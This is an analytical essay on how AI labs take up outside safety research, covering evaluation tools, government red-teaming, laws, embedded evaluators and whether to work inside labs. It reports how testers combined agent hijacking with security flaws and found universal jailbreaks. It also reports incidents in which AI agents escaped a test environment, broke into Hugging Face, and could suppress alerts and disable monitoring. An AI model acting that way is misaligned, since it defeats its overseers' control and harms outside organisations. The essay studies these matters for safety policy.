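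Before deciding, Apollo's staff spent three months building evaluations in Inspect and running them at scale. They hit various problems but thought none were fundamental. Some of Inspect's features were better than their own, such as tools for web browsing and for approving a model's actions before it takes them. Apollo also expected Inspect to gain secure sandboxes for agents and tools for tests that look inside a model, which would have taken Apollo months to build. The institute released its sandboxing toolkit in August 2025, so at least part of what Apollo expected has happened.

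Inspect's developers seem to have mattered as much as its code in Apollo's decision to adopt it. They often answered complex questions within minutes or hours, and added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. Apollo began the trial sceptical, worried about the effort of switching and the loss of control. By the end it was convinced that the team was competent, would listen, and would maintain the software for at least a few years. It decided to retire its own framework and build all new evaluations in Inspect.

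Apollo asked whether the tool did the job, what it would make worse and how much work the change would take, much as Neel Nanda's list of what labs weigh would suggest. But Apollo was also choosing a long-term supplier. A university team whose funding ends when the paper comes out can't promise to answer questions two years later, and a cautious user might turn down its monitor for that reason alone.

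The decision was also easier than a lab's would be because Apollo is small, its evaluators were choosing a tool for their own work, and a bad choice would have slowed its research but not upset millions of customers. Apollo's post is strong evidence of why Apollo switched, but not of how often such trials end in adoption, since groups that go back to their old tool have little reason to announce it.

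### What labs fixed after institute tests

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of what they had changed after British and American government testers attacked their systems. The companies were describing their own changes, so the accounts are good evidence that the changes happened.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the American centre's testers found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The testers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack on the AI agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. The combined attack could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within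 one business day.

The British institute's work with OpenAI lasted longer. From May 2025 its testers tried to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that would get past the safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. The two teams met about once a week, and the testers attacked a prototype, then attacked it again after OpenAI had strengthened it. They submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led OpenAI to change the product, correct how it enforced its rules or train its classifiers further. OpenAI also closed gaps that could let harmful material pass unmonitored.

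Anthropic gave government testers in the US and UK early versions of the classifiers that guard Claude. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several ways the testers found to disguise harmful content. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually, but after one universal jailbreak it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. This is probably the most impressive change in either account, because patching that one jailbreak would have been much less work.

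The institutes' announcements add little independent confirmation. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies' posts for the details. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same. OpenAI does report AISI's judgement that OpenAI's safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried it.

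It is harder to judge how much harm the fixes prevented. OpenAI ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards, and might have found some of the same faults. It also gave the British testers information and privileges that no real attacker would have, so criminals might never have discovered some of the faults that the testers found. Catching the flaws in ChatGPT Agent seems more valuable, because finding them took an unusual mix of conventional hacking and knowledge of AI.

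In December 2025, the UK's AISI reported that the safeguards on every system it had tested could still be bypassed in some way and that protection varied between companies, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). Two months later, AISI announced an automated way of generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

All these fixes were to safeguards the labs had already decided to have. OpenAI's staff didn't need persuading that strangers shouldn't be able to take over a customer's session, and somebody there was already responsible for preventing it. The testers gave them a working demonstration that the protection had failed, which is about the easiest kind of finding for a lab to act on. Neither company describes postponing a launch, giving up a capability or adopting a new kind of safeguard because of an institute's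 results. Any of these would be better evidence for a theory of change in which an institute persuades a reluctant lab.

Neither account names an outside paper, dataset or tool that helped the government testers find these faults. The testers no doubt drew on published research, as all security specialists do. The public record shows that institutes use some outside work and that labs have fixed problems after institute tests, but it contains no case where a particular piece of outside research can be traced through an institute to a change in a lab's product.

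### Testing by consent

Both companies took part voluntarily. The American centre's later agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are also meant to lead to what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". A lab can therefore decide whether an institute sees an unreleased model and how much the testers find.

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers more access than ordinary customers get. Anthropic supplied versions of its models without safeguards, documents on how its safeguards worked, and the classifiers' scores as the testers tried to get past the safeguards. OpenAI let the British testers read its safety monitor's reasoning and stopped its systems from banning their accounts. Anthropic concluded that deeper access helps testers find more sophisticated flaws. A lab could therefore make an institute's report less embarrassing by giving it only the access an ordinary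 customer gets, and still announce that the government had tested its model.

Institutes can test an open model without anyone's permission, as they did with Kimi K3. But in that case the developer hasn't agreed to consider their findings, and it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

In its public reports, Britain's AISI doesn't seem to have gone easy on labs to keep its access. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Even if the institute can't order a fix, customers, journalists and politicians can question the lab about published findings. The American centre gave up this way of putting pressure on labs when it stopped publishing.

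Labs have also kept giving institutes access to their models, although they do so voluntarily. By May 2026 five companies had agreements with the American centre, according to Tom's Hardware. They included Anthropic, which renegotiated its agreement despite a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. Labs get free expert testing under these agreements and can tell customers about it. OpenAI has even asked the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems and to strengthen the centre.

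The companies' interests could change, though, and little in America would hold them to the arrangement. As of May 2026 the centre had no permanent basis in law, and Congress hadn't passed any of the bills that would give it one. In June 2026 the president ordered officials to design another voluntary scheme, which may build on the centre's evaluations, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of models (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The White House completed the scheme in August but hadn't published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

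Under the order, a developer may give the government access to its most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. If testers found a flaw on the 25th day, the developer would easily have time for a repair like the one OpenAI made to ChatGPT Agent. Rebuilding a set of safeguards, as Anthropic did, might take much longer, and the developer alone would decide whether to wait.

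## Can law and outside pressure make labs adopt research?

A lab can turn down the university team's monitor or a government's offer to test its models. Lawmakers could take that choice away, and some safety groups based their plans on expecting them to.

### A plan that relied on law

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) describes in unusual detail a plan for outside auditors to examine labs' models, training plans, security and management, and to catch dangerous models before deployment. Good tests would also help researchers. A lab that learned during training that its alignment technique had failed could try another, whereas without the tests it might find out only after an accident.

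Apollo listed eight assumptions behind this plan. The first two were that regulations would require external, independent audits and that they would require action after worrying results. In 2023 the leading labs were friendly towards auditors, but Apollo expected friction as models became both riskier and more profitable to release. It wanted regulators to choose the auditors, because letting labs choose would create competition to make audits cheaper and therefore weaker. On the second assumption, Apollo wrote that "there is not much point in doing audits" if nobody acts on the auditors' recommendations.

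Critics of the evaluation groups reply that both assumptions are false, and that the groups' work is worth little until someone passes the missing laws. They also think the work does harm by drawing money and people away from campaigning for those laws, and by leaving the public to prove that a model is dangerous when companies should have to prove that it is safe. Groups that need a lab's permission to test its models also have a reason to keep quiet about what worries them. As far as these critics know, no outside evaluation has caused a company to block, delay or restrict a model. The early version of Claude Opus 4 that Apollo advised against deploying is at most a possible exception.

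Some of this criticism goes too far. Apollo presented the two assumptions as conditions for auditing to work in the long run, and acknowledged that auditors could make only non-binding recommendations at the time. Some of its other hopes, such as persuading politicians with a striking test result, don't require an existing law. Defenders of evaluations add that legislators can more easily require a test that somebody already knows how to run. American drug regulation developed gradually in this way. Congress didn't make manufacturers prove that a drug worked before selling it until 1962, after decades of weaker rules and a public outcry over a drug disaster.

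The worry about dependence is harder to answer, because outsiders can't tell when an evaluator has held back criticism. But METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research and by October had much deeper access to the company, so an evaluator doesn't always lose access by criticizing a lab.

### What the laws require

Whether Apollo's two assumptions are false now depends on where a lab does business.

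| Law | Who must comply, and when | What it makes compulsory | What it leaves to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, since August 2025; the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026 | Up-to-date evaluations, steps to reduce risks, security and incident reports; companies that sign the code also need a safety framework, a report on each model and usually outside evaluators | Whether to sign the code, which evaluators to hire and which safeguards to use |
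| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million, since January 2026 | A published framework that the company must follow, a report with each new model, and incident reports | The danger thresholds, tests and safeguards, and whether to use outside evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies, from January 2027 | A published framework and prompt incident reports | Much the same as in California |
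| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers, with audits from 2028 | Independent audits | The choice of safety techniques |

Apollo's first assumption is therefore partly true in Europe and should become true in Illinois. Under the European code, a company doesn't have to use outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The company also picks the evaluator, as Apollo feared. California only requires a company to disclose how much it used outside evaluators. Earlier versions of the California and New York bills required audits, but legislators removed those requirements.

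The second assumption holds best in Europe. The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For a lab with $10 billion in revenue, that is up to $300 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation in California. But the Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, so it is too early to tell how willing it is to use them.

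California's law requires labs to publish a framework, but it doesn't require them to use a particular method. If a lab promises in its framework to screen requests with a monitor, switching the monitor off could break the law, but a lab that never promised a monitor doesn't have to install one. A lab can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A law like this gives labs a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less, or to promise only to act "as appropriate".

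The European wording gives outside researchers more leverage because it requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. Suppose the university team publishes a much better way of testing monitors and several evaluators start using it. A lab that sticks to an older test might then struggle to show that it meets the standard. The team would still need to persuade regulators and standards bodies, as well as other researchers, that its test is part of the state of the art, which could take years. But if it succeeded, the test would matter to every leading lab that sells its models in Europe, including labs that would otherwise have ignored the team.

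A court can be more specific than either kind of law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The case rests on older, general laws against public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonk (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* that the state wants to force OpenAI to use monitoring systems and secure testing, with penalties of $2,500 per violation.

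Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also argues OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. If a court agreed, companies' voluntary promises would become more binding throughout the state, whether or not SB 53 covered them. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July. The claims are still allegations, and the court could order monitoring without specifying whose monitor OpenAI must use. But Bonta pointed to OpenAI's own finding that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, so an order might create sudden demand for a monitor that agents can't switch off.

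### Pressure without a law

In Buck Shlegeris's model of adoption, labs act when pressure is greater than inconvenience, and the pressure doesn't have to come from governments. Farm animal campaigners have often changed companies' practices without legislation. By their own count, they won about 3,000 corporate policies in a decade, and 88% of the companies that had promised to stop using eggs from caged hens by a recent deadline did so.

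A former campaigner's rule of thumb is that a company gives in when it expects to lose more from the campaign than from the concession. A restaurant chain that gives in on eggs pays somewhat more for one ingredient. A frontier lab may believe that delaying a model risks its whole future, and campaigners can't easily threaten it with a larger loss. But a lab in a close race could also lose a lot from even a few weeks of disruption, which would give campaigners more power over it than over a supermarket.

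Either way, the rule suggests asking for things that cost little. Campaigners also need a demand they can check. A lab could easily agree to "take misuse seriously," but nobody could enforce that, and the lab could satisfy even "install a monitor" with one that blocks almost nothing. It might be better to demand that the lab publish how many attacks its monitor misses on a test run by an outside group. Farm campaigners could point to existing certification standards, but AI campaigners have fewer to choose from, so researchers may help more by writing good standards than by joining the protest.

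Customers and insurers are less promising, at least for the most extreme risks. A bank may well choose a supplier whose models don't leak its data, but it has little reason to ask whether a model would deceive its developer. An insurer could require a lab to use a monitor, as it might require sprinklers in a warehouse. But it would have to price disasters that have never happened, and a lab that disliked the requirement might go without insurance.

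Employees are better placed to press a lab because they understand the technical problems. Public criticism can also work quickly when a lab has just had an embarrassing incident, and in September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had just had one.

### Outside evaluators inside the labs

That month, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged to match the commitment. Both companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken out of security tests and into other organisations' systems. They also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that commits them to working with outside auditors or evaluators.

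Anthropic has carried out much of its pledge with one evaluator. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public.

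METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to take more of METR's reasoning on trust and outside researchers can't build on the missing evidence.

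Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Reuters reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting company, is also an evaluator, and Anthropic will pay it directly. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Apollo similarly warned in 2023 that auditors with only a few large customers would be afraid to upset them.

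OpenAI took longer and promised its evaluators less. In September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, including Transluce and Goodfire, two research groups that develop ways of understanding what AI models do.

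| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI approves which staff Apollo can interview and may redact its reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
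| Transluce | Check how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Study models' internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Some details of these limits come from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a critical article in a magazine whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. But the assessors' own announcements confirm several of them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the group's work as a six-week pilot. Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has refused.

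NPR found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). A safety researcher told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible assessors when nobody was forcing it to, but concluded that the programme didn't meet Altman's commitment. His conclusion seems fair. The phrase "employee-level access" was vague enough for two companies to make similar promises and deliver quite different things.

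Even with more access, evaluators may struggle to analyse all the material they get. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face incident. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Outside tools that help a few people search millions of records reliably could therefore be very useful to embedded evaluators.

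The pledges have created new users for this kind of research. METR recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitors and has provisionally agreed to do so again, so a university team with a good set of attacks on monitors could offer it to METR, which already has a reason to use it inside a lab. OpenAI and Anthropic promised access and some freedom to publish, but they didn't promise to follow the evaluators' advice. Apollo's second assumption still depends on the labs' goodwill where the law doesn't apply.

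### Could safety research increase the risk?

If labs are free to ignore safety research, the careful ones will probably use more of it than the others. An essay on an online forum, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, argues that this could make a catastrophe more likely. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity or does something comparably bad.) The argument has four premises:

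1. Labs with more capable AI improve it faster than labs with less capable AI.
2. Cautious labs improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless labs are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious labs will adopt more outside safety standards than reckless labs.

Suppose researchers show that models need a long new series of tests, and only the cautious labs run them. Those labs slow down, and the reckless ones take the lead. Investors move their money to the leaders, who also use their better models to build still better ones. Eventually the cautious labs hardly matter, and a reckless lab builds the most dangerous systems. On this argument, weak safety research would have been better, because the cautious labs would have kept up.

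The first premise is plausible, since successful labs attract money and AI now does some AI development. But a leading lab's methods also spread to its rivals through published papers and staff who change jobs. Anthropic's redactions of METR's report suggest that Anthropic considers such leaks a threat to its lead.

The essay's author thinks the second premise may be the weakest. It is clearly true of some measures, such as refusing a profitable contract or delaying a release. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which stopped federal contractors from using its products. But the author acknowledges that the top labs have similar capabilities despite their differences on safety. Recklessness can slow a lab down too. The Hugging Face incident led to an outside investigation and a lawsuit that could force OpenAI to change how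 it works. The author replies that a really dangerous model might hide its intentions until it was too late for a setback to help.

The third premise is hard to dispute in general, but it is hard to tell which labs are cautious. Anthropic's safety framework scored highest, yet the company left its weapons filters off for contractors. If labs differ less in practice than in their documents, it matters less which of them leads.

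The evidence for the fourth premise is mixed. Only some labs have brought in embedded evaluators, and the two labs that made similar pledges gave their evaluators different access. But RLHF spread across the industry without any law requiring it. Laws such as SB 53 also weaken the premise a little, because they require every large developer they cover to publish a framework and follow it.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on how much a technique slows the cautious lab down. For example, a cautious lab and a reckless lab might each have a 50% chance of building the first extremely powerful AI. The chance of that lab causing a catastrophe might be 5% if the cautious lab builds it first and 20% if the reckless lab does.

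Total risk = 50% × 5% + 50% × 20% = 12.5%

The cautious lab adopts a new technique that the reckless lab ignores. The technique halves the cautious lab's risk to 2.5%, but slows it down so much that its chance of winning falls to 40%.

Total risk = 40% × 2.5% + 60% × 20% = 13%

The technique works, but using it makes the world slightly less safe. If it hadn't slowed the cautious lab, the total risk would have fallen to 11.25%. With these invented numbers, the technique raises the total risk once it pushes the cautious lab's chance of winning below about 43%.

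Suppose instead that researchers develop a much weaker technique, which cuts a lab's risk by only a tenth but is so cheap that both labs use it.

Total risk = 50% × 4.5% + 50% × 18% = 11.25%

This does as much good as halving the cautious lab's risk without slowing that lab down, because most of the danger comes from the reckless lab.

The best reply to the essay is therefore that many useful techniques cost very little or improve the product. RLHF improved the product, and Google's probes and inoculation prompting add little or nothing to running costs. Even a reckless lab has little reason to refuse such techniques, and using them puts a cautious lab at almost no disadvantage. The author concedes that safety research might keep testing from slowing labs down much, but suspects that investors could avoid cautious labs anyway.

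This reply doesn't cover expensive precautions, such as holding back a model for months, which may matter most with very dangerous systems. For those precautions, the author's remedy of more lobbying and policy work makes sense, ideally without cutting research budgets. Legislators would also need the research, since they can't sensibly require a test that nobody has invented. A team whose method would slow a lab down a lot should therefore plan from the start how a regulator could require every lab to use it, for example by writing it up as a standard with a clear pass mark.

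## Is research more likely to be used if it is done inside a lab?

The university team could take jobs at a lab and build its monitor there instead of trying to persuade the lab from outside. People inside a lab helped with nearly every well-known case of adoption, which seems to favour this approach. But the comparison isn't a fair test, because lab staff usually have far more computing power than outsiders and tend to choose problems their employer already cares about. A lab would therefore use more of its own research even if the researchers' location made no difference in itself.

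### What insiders know and can do

Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours that Google DeepMind's safety team is much better placed than anyone outside the company to get a safety technique into Gemini. Its members know which evaluations the decision-makers care about, including some that aren't public. They can also experiment on the real models and write the code themselves. Outsiders can learn some of what the team knows by asking, but they can't change the code that serves Gemini.

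Even people who think outsiders are essential concede much of this. One advocate of outside work, writing in 2026, made a rough guess that a lab's staff are between 3 and 100 times more productive than outsiders at reducing the risks from their own lab. Lab staff have unpublished results and more computing power, know which techniques the lab already uses, and have permission to install new ones.

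Doing research inside a lab doesn't guarantee that the lab will use it, though. Nanda says that his team has a lot of freedom to decide what to study, but that getting a technique into a production model is much harder.

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, doubts that technical staff can steer a company's larger decisions. According to Rob Wiblin, who had interviewed her, she thinks many machine learning researchers joined labs hoping to influence managers. But that takes a specialised skill, which involves talking to everyone and building a consensus. Researchers spend most of their time on research and may not be good at internal politics anyway.

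Nanda partly agrees. He thinks joining a lab out of concern for safety, without a plan, is "probably better than nothing". At Google DeepMind, a few senior safety staff deal with the rest of the company, and most of the others give them evidence that a technique works, a cheaper version of it, or finished code. Barnes's doubt therefore applies more to a researcher who hopes to talk managers out of a launch than to one who wants to install a monitor. Both may be biased, since Barnes built an outside organisation and Nanda runs a team at a lab.

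### Nanda's advice to outsiders

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that outside researchers should aim for work convincing enough that a lab's safety team thinks it worth its own time to "flesh out the evidence base". He doesn't expect outsiders to produce all the evidence a lab needs. The university team, for example, would only have to give somebody at Google a good reason to spend two weeks testing whether its monitor works on Gemini.

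This divides the adoption assumption into two parts. If the team has a 30% chance of persuading a safety team to try the monitor, and a third of such trials end in deployment, the overall chance is still 10%, as in the original example. The team has much more influence over the first step than the second, but it can make deployment more likely by keeping the monitor cheap and limiting how many people at the lab have to agree to it.

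Nanda also advises outsiders to talk to lab staff throughout a project, as he says Redwood and METR do. If a lab employee mentions in the second month that the monitor has to handle very long prompts, the team can redesign it. After publication, the employee can only use the monitor as it is or not use it. Nanda admits that keeping up this contact is hard.

He thinks outsiders often write to the wrong person. The head of a safety team gets too many emails, while someone who joined in the past year has more time, knows enough to give useful advice, and can pass a promising idea upwards. The emails most likely to get a reply are short and ask a question the reader can answer in a minute. The university team might ask, "Would a false-alarm rate of 0.1% rule this out?"

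Research can also enter a lab when the lab hires the researcher. Arthur Conmy, who helped build Google's safeguards, was once Nanda's trainee in the MATS programme. Of the roughly 50 people Nanda had mentored, Wiblin counted about seven now doing important work at frontier labs. Nanda calls a paper "a portable credential", because labs care about good research wherever someone did it. A project whose technique nobody adopts might still help a safety-minded researcher get hired. That is a separate theory of change, and its impact depends on whether the lab would otherwise have hired somebody equally good.

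### Reasons to stay outside

An outside team can offer the same monitor to every lab, whereas an employee's work may never leave the company. Suppose an employee has a 30% chance of getting the monitor into their own lab's products, and an outside team has a 10% chance at each of four labs. On average, the employee's monitor reaches 0.3 labs and the outside team's reaches 0.4. These numbers are invented, and the outside team's four chances probably aren't independent, because a monitor with too many false alarms would fail at every lab.

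The advocate of outside work thinks this advantage is real but small, and would discount research done inside a lab by perhaps 20% because it is harder to export to other labs. Nobody knows which lab will be ahead in three years, and employees of a lab that falls behind may find it awkward to move to the leader.

Outsiders are also freer to choose what they work on and to say what they think. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, a funder's argument for supporting people outside the major labs, notes that labs prioritise research that suits their strengths. It also suggests that outsiders may be more comfortable disagreeing with a lab's prevailing view or pointing out irresponsible behaviour. A lab can pressure its employees through their jobs, shares and confidentiality agreements, though outside evaluators also depend on the lab for access.

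Governments may also trust outsiders more. A regulator choosing someone to check a lab's claims will probably prefer a person with no financial stake in the lab, and even a past job there could be a problem. Dean Ball, a policy commentator, believed that the US administration had dropped an official named Burns because of his association with Anthropic. This is one person's interpretation of one case, but a researcher who hopes to advise a regulator later may want to consider it before joining a lab.

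Independence matters less for a monitor than for a judgement about whether a model is safe to release, because lab engineers can test a monitor themselves.

### Three kinds of lab

Whether to join a lab also depends on who already works there. The advocate of outside work describes three kinds of lab. A reasonable lab takes the risks seriously and generally chooses well. A second kind won't take reasonable precautions by default, but has 10 to 30 safety-minded staff who direct about 3% of its computing power. The worst kind has no such staff and dismisses catastrophic risks.

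| Kind of lab | Who might take up the monitor | What an outside team has to assume | Share of outsiders' importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | A large, well-equipped safety team | The team has something the lab couldn't easily make itself | 4% |
| 10 to 30 safety-minded staff | Those few people | They have the time and permission to install it | 33% |
| No safety-minded staff | People who build the product | The monitor makes the product better, or someone forces the lab to use it | 11% |

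The percentages are sums of the advocate's guesses, which the advocate calls "mostly vibes", about why outsiders matter. They aren't chances of adoption. The remaining 52% covers other reasons, such as work with governments.

A reasonable lab is the most likely to use a good monitor but also the most likely to have built one already. The advocate thinks that anyone who wants to reduce the risks from such a lab should probably join it.

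In the middle case, the few safety staff may be so busy implementing techniques that they have no time to invent any. Outsiders could invent them, using open models and the public versions of closed ones, and hand over the results. The university team's plan fits this case best, but it depends on a handful of people who might leave or lose an argument with their managers. Even here, the advocate suspects that joining the safety staff would do more good than supplying them with research.

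Much of the 33% comes from putting pressure on the lab, which outsiders can do more freely than its employees. For example, the advocate suggests that labs may have worked harder to prevent jailbreaks because outsiders kept finding them. If so, the labs responded to evidence of a problem and didn't need to adopt an outside solution.

The lab with no safety-minded staff would use the monitor only for commercial reasons. The advocate is very pessimistic about this, since the lab's engineers would probably be better than outsiders at improving their own product. A team that expects such a lab to build the most dangerous models should plan for a different user, such as a regulator.

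Nanda would like every frontier lab to have an excellent safety team, but he doesn't think everyone should rush to join the less careful labs. He told 80,000 Hours that many people would have little impact there. The exceptions, he said, are people who are good at getting things done in organisations, can work happily with people they disagree with, and don't drift towards their colleagues' opinions. Nanda finds the last of these a bit hard himself, and advises people to stay away unless they are better at it than he is.

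### Redwood's choice

Redwood Research nearly moved its work inside AI companies. In late 2023 it published a paper on AI control, which means keeping AI systems from causing a disaster even if they are trying to cause one. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt say they planned to get the paper some attention, write some blog posts, then dissolve Redwood and go to work at AI companies to put the ideas into practice. At the time, they thought this was probably the most effective way to get the work done.

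Greenblatt says they stayed independent because of "a bunch of different factors", which he doesn't name. He still considers the original plan reasonable, although their view has changed somewhat. Redwood's decision therefore isn't evidence for any particular argument against joining a lab, but it does show that two people who cared a great deal about labs using their work weren't convinced they had to work at one.

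Because Redwood was considering the move, staff who asked how secure their jobs were got the answer "Not at all. Who knows?" Redwood also became less keen to hire, and people became less keen to join. It had four full-time staff when it wrote the paper, and at one point only Shlegeris and Greenblatt remained, though some of the earlier departures were due to disappointing projects. By the time of the podcast it had grown to 12.

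Independence has since let Redwood deal with rival labs. It has worked with Anthropic employees on inoculation prompting, reviewed a draft report for OpenAI, and criticised Anthropic in public. An Anthropic employee could hardly have done all of this. But none of it shows that a lab has put Redwood's own techniques into production.

Outside work can also be easy to overlook. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall an earlier Redwood project that OpenAI researchers cited in a similar paper that used simpler methods. Shlegeris roughly estimates that the OpenAI paper got a thousand times as much attention, which Greenblatt attributes largely to better promotion. Attention isn't the same as adoption, but a technique is less likely to be tried if few people have heard of it.

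Redwood has considered recruiting from labs. Shlegeris wonders whether some capable people should leave labs to join Redwood, especially from Anthropic, which already has many safety staff. He thinks leaving makes less sense for people at other companies, and he wasn't confident enough to make the pitch to the Anthropic staff he most wanted to hire.

### Access to the models

An outside result is less useful to a lab if the researchers couldn't test it on anything like the lab's models. For example, a probe needs access to a model's internal activations, so a university team might have to train one on a smaller open model. The lab would then have to repeat the work on its own model to find out whether the method worked there.

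Redwood has had this problem. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say one early project suffered because the available models were "just very dumb". Greenblatt later got most of the main results of a well-known study of Claude 3 Opus in about six weeks, starting with little more than carefully written prompts. He thinks the best work of this kind now requires reinforcement learning, so researchers need a capable model they can train as well as prompt.

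According to one outsider, in late June 2026 the labs' most powerful internal models were unavailable to the public at any price and to almost all outside safety groups. The models that labs release may have filters that interfere with research. One safety researcher said that filters against cyberattacks on Claude Opus 4.8 had been a huge problem for their group, and that the filters on Claude Fable 5 blocked a wider range of the group's work. Others disagreed about how often Fable refused questions on training and unusual model designs. These are anecdotes from an online discussion, but they suggest that a team can't assume it will be able to finish an experiment on a public model.

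Filters can also make results misleading. If the university team tests its monitor on a public model that refuses most dangerous requests, it will see few of the answers the monitor is supposed to catch. The lab may want to use the monitor on an internal model without those filters, which would produce a quite different mix of answers.

Evaluators sometimes get better access. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards to test before release, but Apollo said it had no version of Fable without Anthropic's strict filters on AI research. Under the European Code of Practice, teams evaluating a model should, where appropriate, get the version with the fewest safeguards. A university team that isn't doing one of those evaluations can't rely on that provision.

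Delays could matter much more if AI starts doing most AI research. In one set of forecasts, the newest models speed up software research 84-fold in February 2029, while models three months older speed it up only 9-fold. An outside team limited to the older models would work at about a ninth of the lab's pace, and the lab might change its systems several times before the team finished one project. An outsider who used these forecasts thinks they exaggerate the gap, because much outside work depends on things other than software. The forecasts are also guesses about a situation that may never arise.

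Labs may eventually have their own reasons to give outside researchers better access. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably want to depend less on trusting every employee, so they may build tools that let people train and study a model without being able to copy or misuse it. Giving outsiders the same tools would then take relatively little extra work. Until then, the university team could test its monitor on several open models of different sizes and give the code to a lab employee who can run it on the lab's internal model.

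## What evidence would support the assumption for a given project?

Suppose the university team emails somebody at a lab about its planned monitor and gets the reply "This looks great!" The reply is good evidence that the lab will use the monitor only if people send such replies much more often when they will later use the work than when they won't. Friendly people praise most things, so it is very weak evidence. If the same person spends three weeks getting permission to share a sample of real prompts, the team has much better evidence, because few people would go to that trouble for a monitor they never expected to try.

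### Before the project starts

A team can look for six kinds of evidence before it starts. From weakest to strongest, they are general interest, a named person who wants the result, a stated requirement, data or staff time from the user, a trial, and the user's past use of similar work.

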